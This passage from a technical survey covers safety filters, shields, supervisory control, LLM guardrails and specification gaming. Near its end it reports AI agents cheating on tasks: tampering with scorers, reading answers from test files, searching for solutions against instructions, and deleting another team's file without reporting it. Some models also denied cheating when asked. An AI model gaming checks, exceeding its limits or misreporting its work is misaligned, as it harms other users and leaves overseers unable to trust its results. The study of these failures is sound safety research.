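All of this work easily passes the test of priority, even if we date the CMDP to Altman's book. It also does well on the test of sameness. In a chatbot, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the cost comes at the end of the answer. Altman's exact methods can't be used because nobody can list all possible answers, but the constrained problem and the multiplier carry over.

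*Safe RLHF* adapts earlier work and credits it, so it does not count as independent rediscovery. Dai and colleagues present it as the first combination of two existing frameworks, and they cite Altman for the CMDP and Dimitri Bertsekas for the multiplier. They added the separate human judgments and a cost model learned from them, neither of which is in the older theory.

The reference list in Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* also illustrates why citations are weak evidence of reading. It dates Altman's 1999 book to 2021, the year of a reissue, as does *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. It omits Stooke and colleagues, Ray and colleagues, and constrained policy optimization, although *Safe RLHF* combines a multiplier with PPO much as Ray and colleagues had done. *Safe RLHF* also divides the penalized objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates from growing too large, as Stooke and colleagues do. Dai and colleagues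 may have picked up these techniques from shared software or worked them out themselves. By contrast, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) credits Ray and colleagues for the combination with PPO.

The oscillation of the multiplier is the closest thing to a rediscovery. Achiam and colleagues observed it in 2017 and cited lecture notes on optimization for the method, but not Platt and Barr, who had explained the oscillation in 1988. They also didn't cite Magnus Hestenes or Michael Powell, who had separately published a modified multiplier method in 1969 that adds similar friction. The 1988 analysis assumes continuous time and exact measurements, which a learning robot doesn't have, but the oscillation it predicts did appear in Safety Gym. However, the 2017 paper presents the oscillation as a known weakness of a rival method,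 not as a discovery.

Knowing the explanation would probably have changed the work, so the case passes the test of value. Achiam and colleagues responded to the oscillation with a complicated new algorithm, but the plain multiplier then proved better at enforcing limits. In 2020, Achiam and two colleagues returned to the 1988 analysis and fixed the oscillation by adding two terms to one line of the old method.

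As far as Stooke and colleagues could tell, the PID update itself is new. They found that recent optimization textbooks adjust the multiplier using only the size of the violation, never its rate of change. Control engineers had used proportional, integral and derivative terms together for decades to control machines. Like Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, the update could have been derived from existing work, but no one had done so.

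[^kl]: The extra penalty here is the weight times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

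## Overriding unsafe actions: supervisors, safety filters, shields and agent guardrails

A limit on expected cost lets an agent take a dangerous action occasionally, provided the average stays low. When even one failure is unacceptable, engineers can instead put a *safety filter* between the agent and the world. This separate component changes the agent's action only when it would make failure unavoidable. Control engineers, computer security researchers and reinforcement learning researchers have all developed versions of this idea, often without citing one another. More recently, some of them have tried to build such filters for language models.

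### A car that can no longer stop

A car is moving toward a wall at 20 meters per second, and full braking slows it by 5 meters per second every second. At speed *v* and braking rate *b*, it needs *v*²/(2*b*) meters to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40. At 39 meters from the wall, it can no longer stop in time, and even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 3 meters per second. A monitor that only detects collisions would not raise an alarm until the impact, about three seconds later.

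The *safe set* consists of the states from which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever. For this car, it contains every distance *x* and speed *v* with *x* ≥ *v*²/10. The filter has to check whether the proposed action would keep the car in this set. Suppose it checks once a second, the car is 50 meters away at 20 meters per second, and the proposed action is to keep that speed. The car needs 40 meters to stop, so it could still stop now, but in a second it would be only 30 meters away. The filter therefore has to brake immediately.

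Two papers from different fields use almost the same example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a car heading for a cliff, and *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes one approaching stopped traffic.

For a system with finitely many states, a computer can find the safe set by working backward from failure. Suppose the road consists of squares, and the car's speed is the number of squares it moves per step. At each step the car keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves. It crashes if it has to move more squares than are left before the wall. The computer first marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash. It then marks every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no new states to mark. Each number in the table is the round in which the computer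 marks that state.

| Squares left | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe | 2 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Safe | 2 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | Safe | 3 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

At speed 4 with five squares left, the car will crash on the third step even if it brakes. The program computes this without a formula for stopping distance.

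### Supervisors that forbid as little as possible

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a method of this kind for factories and similar systems in 1987. They modeled the system, or *plant*, as a set of states and events. The supervisor watches the events and can disable only some of them, called controllable events.

Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, explain this with a coffee machine. The supervisor can't prevent people from pressing the button, but it can disable grinding, brewing and pouring. The two permitted recipes are one round of grinding with two of brewing, and two rounds of grinding with three of brewing. Both are still possible after the first round of grinding, so the supervisor lets the machine either grind again or start brewing. Once brewing starts, the supervisor disables grinding until the next cup.

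The supervisor must also be *non-blocking*, which means that the plant can always still finish its task. To compute one, a program first combines the plant and the specification into a single graph, and then prunes it:

1. Delete every state that breaks the specification.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
3. Delete every state from which the plant can no longer reach a finished state.
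4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then disable every controllable event that leads to a deleted state.

The mailroom delivery robot can decide whether to cross the landing, but once it starts to cross, slipping is an uncontrollable event. The program deletes the state of being at the bottom of the stairs, then the state of being partway across the landing. It keeps the state of being on the landing, because the robot can still turn back and take the corridor. The supervisor therefore lets the robot walk onto the landing but not across it.

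Now suppose a door locks behind the robot on the landing. The robot would be safe there if it stood still, but it could never deliver the parcel. Step 3 deletes the landing, so the supervisor keeps the robot from going there.

The result is the *least restrictive* supervisor, which allows everything that any safe, non-blocking supervisor allows. If the problem has a solution, exactly one such supervisor exists, because combining the permissions of two acceptable supervisors gives another acceptable supervisor, under a minor technical condition. Engineers still use the theory. Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues (2025) describe version 4.0 of Eclipse ESCET, a toolkit for synthesizing supervisory controllers.

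### Reachability for continuous motion

A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list all its states. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* describes the safe set with a function instead. The designer first chooses a margin ℓ(*s*) that is negative in states that count as failures, such as the distance to the wall. The value of a state is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

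*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [ min over times *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*sₜ*) ].

The safe set contains the states where *V* is at least zero. For the car, *V* = *x* − *v*²/10. At 60 meters and 20 meters per second, *V* is 20 because the car can stop with 20 meters to spare. At 39 meters and the same speed, *V* is −1.

If time passes in steps, *V* satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*s′*) },

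where *s′* is the next state. Bellman's equation for rewards adds up what happens at each step. This one takes a minimum, because a long period of safe driving doesn't make up for a crash. In continuous time it becomes a partial differential equation,

min{ ℓ(*s*) − *V*(*s*), max over *u* of ∇*V*(*s*) · *f*(*s*, *u*) } = 0,

where *u* is the control, *f* gives the rate at which the state changes and ∇*V* is the slope of *V*. While the car is still moving toward the wall, the best it can do is keep *V* constant, which it does by braking fully.

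Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit games in the 1950s supplied a way to handle uncertainty by treating it as an opponent that always does the worst thing possible. For example, if a car is traveling at 20 meters per second and a wet road might reduce its braking rate to 4 meters per second squared, the method assumes the road is wet and allows 50 meters to stop. Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a widely cited version of the method for such games in 2005.

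The usual way to solve the equation is to compute *V* on a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a car with two variables needs 10,000 points, and a system with six needs a trillion. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate *V* for larger systems, but the approximation usually loses the exact guarantee.

### Barrier functions

A filter that uses *V* directly can let the car approach at full speed and then brake as hard as possible at 40 meters. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu and colleagues set out the standard form in a 2016 paper. The designer finds a function *h* that is at least zero in the states the system may occupy, and requires the control *u* to satisfy

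∇*h*(*s*) · *f*(*s*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*s*)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. The system may move toward the edge, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer, and at the edge it can't go any farther.

For the car, *h* = *x* − *v*²/10 works. With α(*h*) = *h*, the inequality limits the acceleration to at most −5 + 5*h*/*v*. At 20 meters per second this gives:

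| Distance to the wall (m) | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 40 | 5 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

At each moment, the filter chooses the permitted control closest to the one the driver wanted. For many systems this is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve many times a second, without the grid. Finding *h* is the difficult part. The distance to the wall, the obvious choice, doesn't work because its rate of change is −*v*, which the brakes can't alter instantly. By the time the inequality fails, there may be no control that satisfies it.

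### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers had a similar problem with programs they didn't trust. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, because it observes only one run, and only the part that has already happened. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point in a run, and nothing later can undo it.

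"Never send a message after reading a private file" is a safety property. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read such a file and, if so, stop the program before it sends anything. "Answer every request eventually" isn't a safety property, because the program might still answer no matter how long it has been silent. A general ban on leaking secrets isn't one either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run.

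A monitor can't always enforce a safety property by stopping the program. Stopping a program usually prevents further harm, but switching off the software that drives a car at 39 meters doesn't stop the car. Ramadge and Wonham had already dealt with this through uncontrollable events. In 2013 David Basin and colleagues revisited Schneider's result and separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

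### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a *shield* to keep reinforcement learning agents safe during and after training. Before learning starts, a program computes the shield from a safety property written in temporal logic. The researchers describe the views of safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "mostly isolated".

The program needs a model of the environment with finitely many states. The model can leave out most details, but it has to include everything the environment might do that matters for safety. The program combines the model with the specification into a game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses its actions. It then works backward from failure, as in the table of squares and speeds, to find the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the specification.

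One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second, and up to 1 liter flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the level could then rise by 6 liters before the valve can close again. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

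A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could make that action lead to a violation. The guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the model rules out.

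They tested shields on a robot in two gridworlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before it runs out of oxygen. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest* the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In most of the other tests, shielded agents learned faster, partly because an agent could learn about several actions from one correction.

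Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by whether they replace an unsafe action, move it to the nearest safe one, or hide it from the agent in advance. Barrier functions usually move the action, and shields can replace or hide it. On a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, all three approaches kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Penalizing the agent whenever the filter intervened improved performance further. But Krasowski and colleagues note that none of these methods can be used without a model of what is safe.

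### The older fields overlooked each other too

Ehlers and colleagues write that control engineers and computer scientists had studied these synthesis problems "largely separately". Computer scientists call their work on Church's problem reactive synthesis. They recast the problem as a game against the environment in the late 1980s, just after Ramadge and Wonham's work appeared.

Supervisory control and reactive synthesis are closely related but not identical. A supervisor restricts an existing plant and should leave it as much freedom as possible. In reactive synthesis there is usually no separate plant, and any winning strategy is enough. Ehlers and colleagues proved that the basic supervisory problem reduces to a synthesis problem that includes a plant and asks for the most permissive strategy. The non-blocking condition also needs a richer logic than the one Pnueli used. As Yin and colleagues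 explain, it concerns whether the plant *could* finish from each point, which cannot be checked by looking at a single run.

Some researchers had seen the connection much earlier. Thistle and Wonham studied control problems in temporal logic in 1986 and later noticed the link to Church's problem. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, write that this link "got mostly lost over time". In 1995 Thistle published an algorithm for supervising systems that run forever, but it was so complicated that, as far as Majumdar and Schmuck know, nobody implemented it. They replaced it with a simpler method based on a kind of game that computer scientists had developed in the meantime.

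The translation is easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot must keep making deliveries as long as people keep the corridor clear. A naive translation is "if the corridor is clear, then deliver", which the robot can satisfy by parking across the corridor. Supervisory control rules this out by requiring that the plant always be able to meet its own assumptions. Majumdar and Schmuck's game includes the same requirement.

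The older results also differ in what they guarantee. A safety goal that can be met always has a least restrictive supervisor, but Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, point out that this isn't true for goals that require something to happen eventually. If the robot must eventually deliver its parcel, a supervisor could limit it to one, two or a hundred visits to the landing first. Any such limit is acceptable, but there is no largest one, and without a limit the robot could go back and forth forever.

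Gagliardi and colleagues took a method from supervisory control that builds a controller piece by piece and adapted it to temporal logic goals. It solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than the usual approach of building the whole model at once could. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) compares the two fields by modeling two examples in a tool from each. So researchers were still working out how the fields' methods compare more than 30 years after Ramadge and Wonham's paper.

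### From text classifiers to safety filters

The usual safety filter for a language model is called a *guardrail*. It classifies the user's request or the model's answer and blocks anything it flags. This works reasonably well for a question about building a bomb, because refusing to answer is safe, but less well for an agent in the middle of a task, when doing nothing can also cause harm. A guardrail may also check only the next action, so it can miss an action that looks harmless but leads to a state the agent can't recover from.

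Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) lay out a plan for applying control theory to this problem. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot how to prepare some food. If the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, the child might choose a metal one. A filter should prevent this by changing the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Their filter has a *monitor*, a *fallback policy* and a rule for switching between them. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep everyone safe after the proposed action. If not, the filter usually switches to the fallback instead of allowing the action. The state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and the filter treats the person as an opponent who might do the worst thing within a range of plausible behavior. The designer has to choose this range carefully, because almost no cooking advice would count as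 safe if the chatbot had to allow for everything a child could conceivably do.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor approves the fallback at the start, the filter avoids failure whatever the underlying model proposes, as long as the person's behavior stays within the assumed range. But "failure" means a state that the AI system itself classifies as a possible failure, and they acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone. The proof also assumes that the monitor correctly predicts what the fallback can do.

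In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter along these lines called ReGuard. They trained ReGuard, a small language model with about a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in simulators. From a text description of the situation, it learns to estimate a number *Q* for each possible action, which represents how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. A negative *Q* means the action is unsafe, and the fallback is the action with the highest *Q*.

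In the driving test, the model had to steer a simulated car past two obstacles using only text. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive the whole way.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that sees the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
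| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did almost as well as the filter with perfect information. The comparison with the GPT models is less informative because ReGuard had trained on this task for 66 hours, with the obstacles always in the same places, while the GPT models hadn't trained on it. Newer models, or GPT-5 with more time to reason, might do much better.

The monitor was weaker than these results suggest. It detected only 56 percent of the proposed actions after which ReGuard's own fallback couldn't have saved the car. Bajcsy and Fisac's proof assumes that such errors don't occur. Pandya and colleagues say that ReGuard has no formal guarantee.

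ReGuard also raised the success rates of three other language models when it was used as a filter for them. It was compared with a version of LlamaGuard, a standard guardrail, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act. Giving LlamaGuard a fallback policy didn't help much. When in control all the time, that policy had driven nearly as well as the filter with perfect information, but LlamaGuard tended to switch to it too late to avoid a crash.

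In a shopping test, the agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose the cart comes to $80, two removals are left, and the most expensive items cost $20 and $15. Removing both would bring the total to $45. If the agent instead removes a $3 item, the lowest total it can reach is $57, so it has already failed before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Eight carts are too few to tell much about which is better.

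In the last test, ReGuard advised another language model that played a human driver. When ReGuard gave advice only in dangerous moments, the share of failed trips fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. With a simulated driver that listened only to urgent advice, the share fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to decide when to give advice and how to persuade the driver.

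### What the filter had to learn

A control engineer would start the car problem with equations of motion. Nobody has such equations for how a website or a person will respond to a language model, so ReGuard had to learn what older methods derive from them. It learned to extract the relevant state from text, predict the long-term results of each action, and recover from danger. This took far more computation. On the same kind of graphics card, Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard in 66 hours and the filter that receives the true positions in one hour.

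They still wrote the safety margin by hand, as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in the driving tests and the budget minus the cart total in the shopping test. They also needed simulators in which the agent could fail many times without hurting anyone. Most tasks people want agents to do have no reliable simulator, and it is much harder to say how far an action is from a breach of privacy, for example.

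### Written rules for agents

Other systems are closer to Schneider's monitors and enforce rules that people write. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules from policy documents and checks another agent's actions against them. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

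Rules like these don't need a simulator, and people can read them. But Pandya and colleagues say that guardrails for agents, including ShieldAgent, mostly classify and block actions based on text or the result of a single step. The older theory helps explain where such checks fall short. Suppose an agent must keep at least $500 in a bank account that holds $1,400, and an automatic payment will take out $800 for rent tomorrow. A $200 purchase passes a check on the next step because it leaves $1,200, but the rent then reduces the balance to $400. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense would block the purchase because the rent is an uncontrollable event.

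Schneider's result also applies to agents, no matter how capable the model doing the checking is. A monitor can enforce "Don't send email after opening a medical record" by blocking actions, but it can't enforce "Reply to every customer" that way. Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property, yet blocking still can't make the agent write a reply. The enforcement system must be able to act, for instance by sending a standard reply itself.

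### Applying the four tests

The reference lists show that researchers drew mainly on the older field closest to their own.

| Work | Reachability | Barrier functions | Ramadge and Wonham | Schneider | 2017 shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | – |
| Pandya and colleagues (2025) | Cited | Cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |

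The 2017 shields are the best candidate for a rediscovery. Ramadge and Wonham's work on supervisors was already 30 years old. A shield that lists the safe actions does the same job as a supervisor that disables the unsafe events, and "minimum interference" for shields corresponds to "least restrictive" for supervisors. But Alshiekh and colleagues added new results on how shields affect learning.

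However, the case for independent rediscovery is weak. Rüdiger Ehlers co-wrote both the shielding paper and the comparison of supervisory control with reactive synthesis, which had appeared the year before, so at least one of the researchers knew the control theory well. They took their method from reactive synthesis and credited the idea of a shield to Bloem and colleagues' 2015 paper. Their work therefore adapts formal methods with credit, but omits closely related work in control engineering.

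That related idea could have been useful. A shield that enforces only "never fall" would let the delivery robot walk onto the landing with the locking door, where it would be safe but stuck. A non-blocking supervisor would keep the robot off the landing. A learning agent might eventually learn to avoid the landing from the missing reward, but only after getting stuck, perhaps many times.

The filters for language models more clearly adapt earlier work and credit it. Bajcsy and Fisac write that they want to build on safety filters "rather than reinvent" them, and Pandya and colleagues cite the control research and explain what they changed.

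Pandya and colleagues could still have used the discrete theory, since a shopping website is closer to Ramadge and Wonham's factories than to a moving car. If a program can read the prices in the cart, it can compute the safe set exactly by subtracting the most expensive items the agent still has time to remove and checking whether the rest costs more than $50. ReGuard trained for 150 hours to approximate this rule and still failed with one cart in eight. The experiment was meant to show that a model can learn a safe set from text, which matters for tasks where no such rule exists. An exact filter would have been a good baseline because it would have shown whether the failure came from ReGuard or from a cart that no agent could have brought down to $50 in time.

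## Specifications satisfied in unintended ways

Shields and supervisors enforce whatever specification they are given. If the specification is wrong, a system can satisfy it and still do something its author did not want. AI safety researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Formal methods researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s, when hardware designs passed their checks for the wrong reasons, and again when they began building programs automatically from specifications.

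### Vacuous passes

Engineers often require a system to answer every request, which they write as **G**(request → **F** answer). An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this formula holds in any system that never receives a request. Suppose a chip designer connects the request wire to the wrong pin, so that no request ever arrives. The model checker reports that the property holds, even if the circuit that answers requests doesn't work.

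*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. Their definition covers formulas of the form "always, if *p* then *q*" in models where *p* can never be true. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM extended it to many other temporal formulas and called such passes *vacuous*. They reported that about 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

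A program can detect a vacuous pass by testing whether each part of the formula makes a difference:

1. Check that the original formula holds.
2. Replace one part with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Here, replace "**F** answer" with "false".
3. Check the new formula, **G**(request → false), which means that no request ever arrives.
4. If the new formula holds too, the part about answers had no effect, so the pass was vacuous.

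One replacement is enough because if the formula holds with "false", it holds with any other replacement. When the new formula fails, the model checker's counterexample is a run in which a request does arrive, so the engineer can see how the system satisfies the original property. Vacuity checking takes a modest amount of computation. *LASA* (2025), which applies it to security properties for chips, bounds the running time by the time for one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

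According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, the definition of vacuity based on replacing pieces of text gives debatable results for too many formulas. Its results can also change when an irrelevant part of the model is altered or the same formula is interpreted in a richer logic. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* considers vacuity when there is a specification but no system yet. For example, if a specification says that a door is always open and that a bell rings whenever the door is shut, every system that meets the specification will meet the bell requirement vacuously.

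### A robot that shuts the door

In synthesis, the program may find a strategy that satisfies the specification by making the "if" part false. For example, the delivery robot could park across the corridor so that it never has to deliver.

Suppose the delivery robot's office has a door that the robot can open and shut. The designer can't promise a delivery through a shut door, so the specification is

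**G** open → **F** delivered,

or "if the door always stays open, the robot eventually delivers the parcel". The robot can satisfy this by going to the office with the parcel. It can also shut the door and stop. The condition is then false, so the whole formula is true, and the parcel is still in the mailroom. Standard synthesis has no reason to prefer the delivery, and shutting the door takes fewer steps.

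Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of the players gets hurt, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of them. They score the four possible outcomes to show what is wrong with the standard approach. Applied to the robot, their scores look like this (only the order within a column matters):

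| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door stays open, parcel arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Door shuts, parcel arrives anyway | 1 | 0.75 |
| Door stays open, parcel doesn't arrive | 0 | 0.25 |
| Door shuts, parcel doesn't arrive | 1 | 0 |

Shutting the door and abandoning the parcel ties for best in one column and comes last in the other.

The designer could repair this specification by changing the condition to "nobody except the robot shuts the door". That works when the designer can separate the robot's actions from everyone else's, but a system can also make others break the assumptions. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, a system must answer each request at the next step. It may assume that clients keep sending requests forever and never repeat one before getting an answer. If the system never answers, the clients must either repeat a request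 or stop sending them. Either choice violates an assumption, so the system meets its specification without answering any requests.

### Remedies in synthesis

Bloem and colleagues judged existing remedies against four goals but proposed no remedy of their own. A system should meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when the assumptions fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. None of the methods they reviewed met all four goals.

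One remedy, used for a common class of specifications called GR(1), is to read the implication more strictly, so that the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the silent system, because its first missed answer comes before any client misbehaves. But if the specification requires an answer "eventually" instead of "at the next step", there is no point at which the system has visibly missed an answer, and the silent system satisfies the specification again.

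Nicolás D'Ippolito and colleagues, whose 2013 work Bloem and colleagues review, defined an *assumption-preserving* system as one that never prevents the environment from keeping its assumptions. They also gave a test that designers can run before synthesis. It swaps the roles of the two players and checks whether the environment could keep the assumptions whatever the system did. If it could, every system the tool can produce is assumption-preserving. The door specification fails the test because nobody can keep the door open against a robot that can shut it. Bloem and colleagues consider the test's condition rather strong, because it also rejects specifications for which a well-behaved solution exists.

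*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) leaves more to the designer. Its method computes the positions from which the system can break the safety assumptions, and the designer compares those positions with their own expectations.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, changed the synthesis algorithm itself. In their example, a robot shares a small maze with a moving obstacle. The robot has to keep visiting two corners, and it may assume that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. A standard tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to leave one of its corners, moves in and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied even though the robot doesn't keep visiting its own corners.

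Majumdar and colleagues require the strategy to be *non-conflicting*: at every point in every run, the environment must still be able to meet its assumptions forever. If the environment meets them whenever the system lets it, the resulting run satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees. Like the non-blocking condition for supervisors, this requirement concerns what could still happen, so it cannot be added to the specification as another clause about single runs.

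On all five mazes tested, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy and the new one did not. In a maze with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states for a maze of the same size. Blocking therefore took far fewer states than doing the task. In theory, the running time of both algorithms grows with the square of the number of states.

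The method assumes the environment can use any option the robot leaves open. If the obstacle must return to a charger before continuing and the robot is in the way, the strategy counts as non-conflicting even though it blocks the obstacle.

A vacuity check on the finished system would catch only some of this behavior. It would report a vacuous pass for a robot that always shuts the door, because the delivery requirement then has no effect on whether the specification is satisfied. But it would miss a robot that permanently shuts the door only when a parcel is too heavy, because in other runs the door stays open and delivery matters. The non-conflicting condition rules out both robots, provided the assumption is that people keep reopening the door.

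### Reward hacking

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking as a case where some clever, easy solution formally maximizes the designer's objective but perverts the designer's intent. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might switch off its vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

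The robot that switches off its vision fits the older theory very closely. "The robot cleans up every mess it sees" is true of a robot that sees nothing, just as "every request is answered" is true of a chip that gets no requests. Majumdar and colleagues describe their blocking strategies in very similar terms, as satisfying "the letter of the specification but not its intent".

Other cases fit less well. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published *Specification gaming*, a post about a catalogue of about 60 examples. In one, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. In another, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. Neither case involves a false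 condition. Both rewards would have passed a vacuity check because they depended on what the agent did, even though they measured the wrong thing.

### Current rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

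Cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Weld and Etzioni's softbot did much the same thing in 1994, when it deleted irreplaceable files to reduce disk use.

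How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the challenge honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Telling the models not to cheat, listing what was forbidden and warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more under some of these instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

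Agents also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

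An agent that looks up the solution after being told not to violates the wording of its instructions as well as their intent, so cases like this aren't specification gaming in the strict sense. A better-written rule wouldn't help, because the problem is enforcement.

### Expectation Alignment

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) approach misspecified rewards with tools that planning researchers would recognize. They start from the idea that a person writes a reward to get certain behavior, based on beliefs about what the robot can do. If those beliefs are wrong, the reward can be wrong too.

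In their framework, an *expectation* limits how often the robot visits some set of states. For example, "never enter the server room" requires a frequency of zero, and "reach the office" requires a frequency above zero. The frequencies are discounted, as in the linear program for constrained Markov decision processes. A reward is good enough for the person if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation in the robot's actual world.

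Their first theorem shows that there may be no correct reward to find. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The robot can't act after that, so the reward has to depend on which switch it presses. If the person has the switches mixed up, any reward they would accept makes the robot press the wrong one, and any reward that makes it press the right one looks wrong to them. Methods that try to recover the person's "true" reward therefore can't work here. The person's expectation, that the robot will end up in the safe state, is the same whether or not they have the switches mixed up.

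Their algorithm works backward from the reward to the expectations:

1. In the world as the person imagines it, find the states that no optimal policy visits. The person may want the robot to avoid these.
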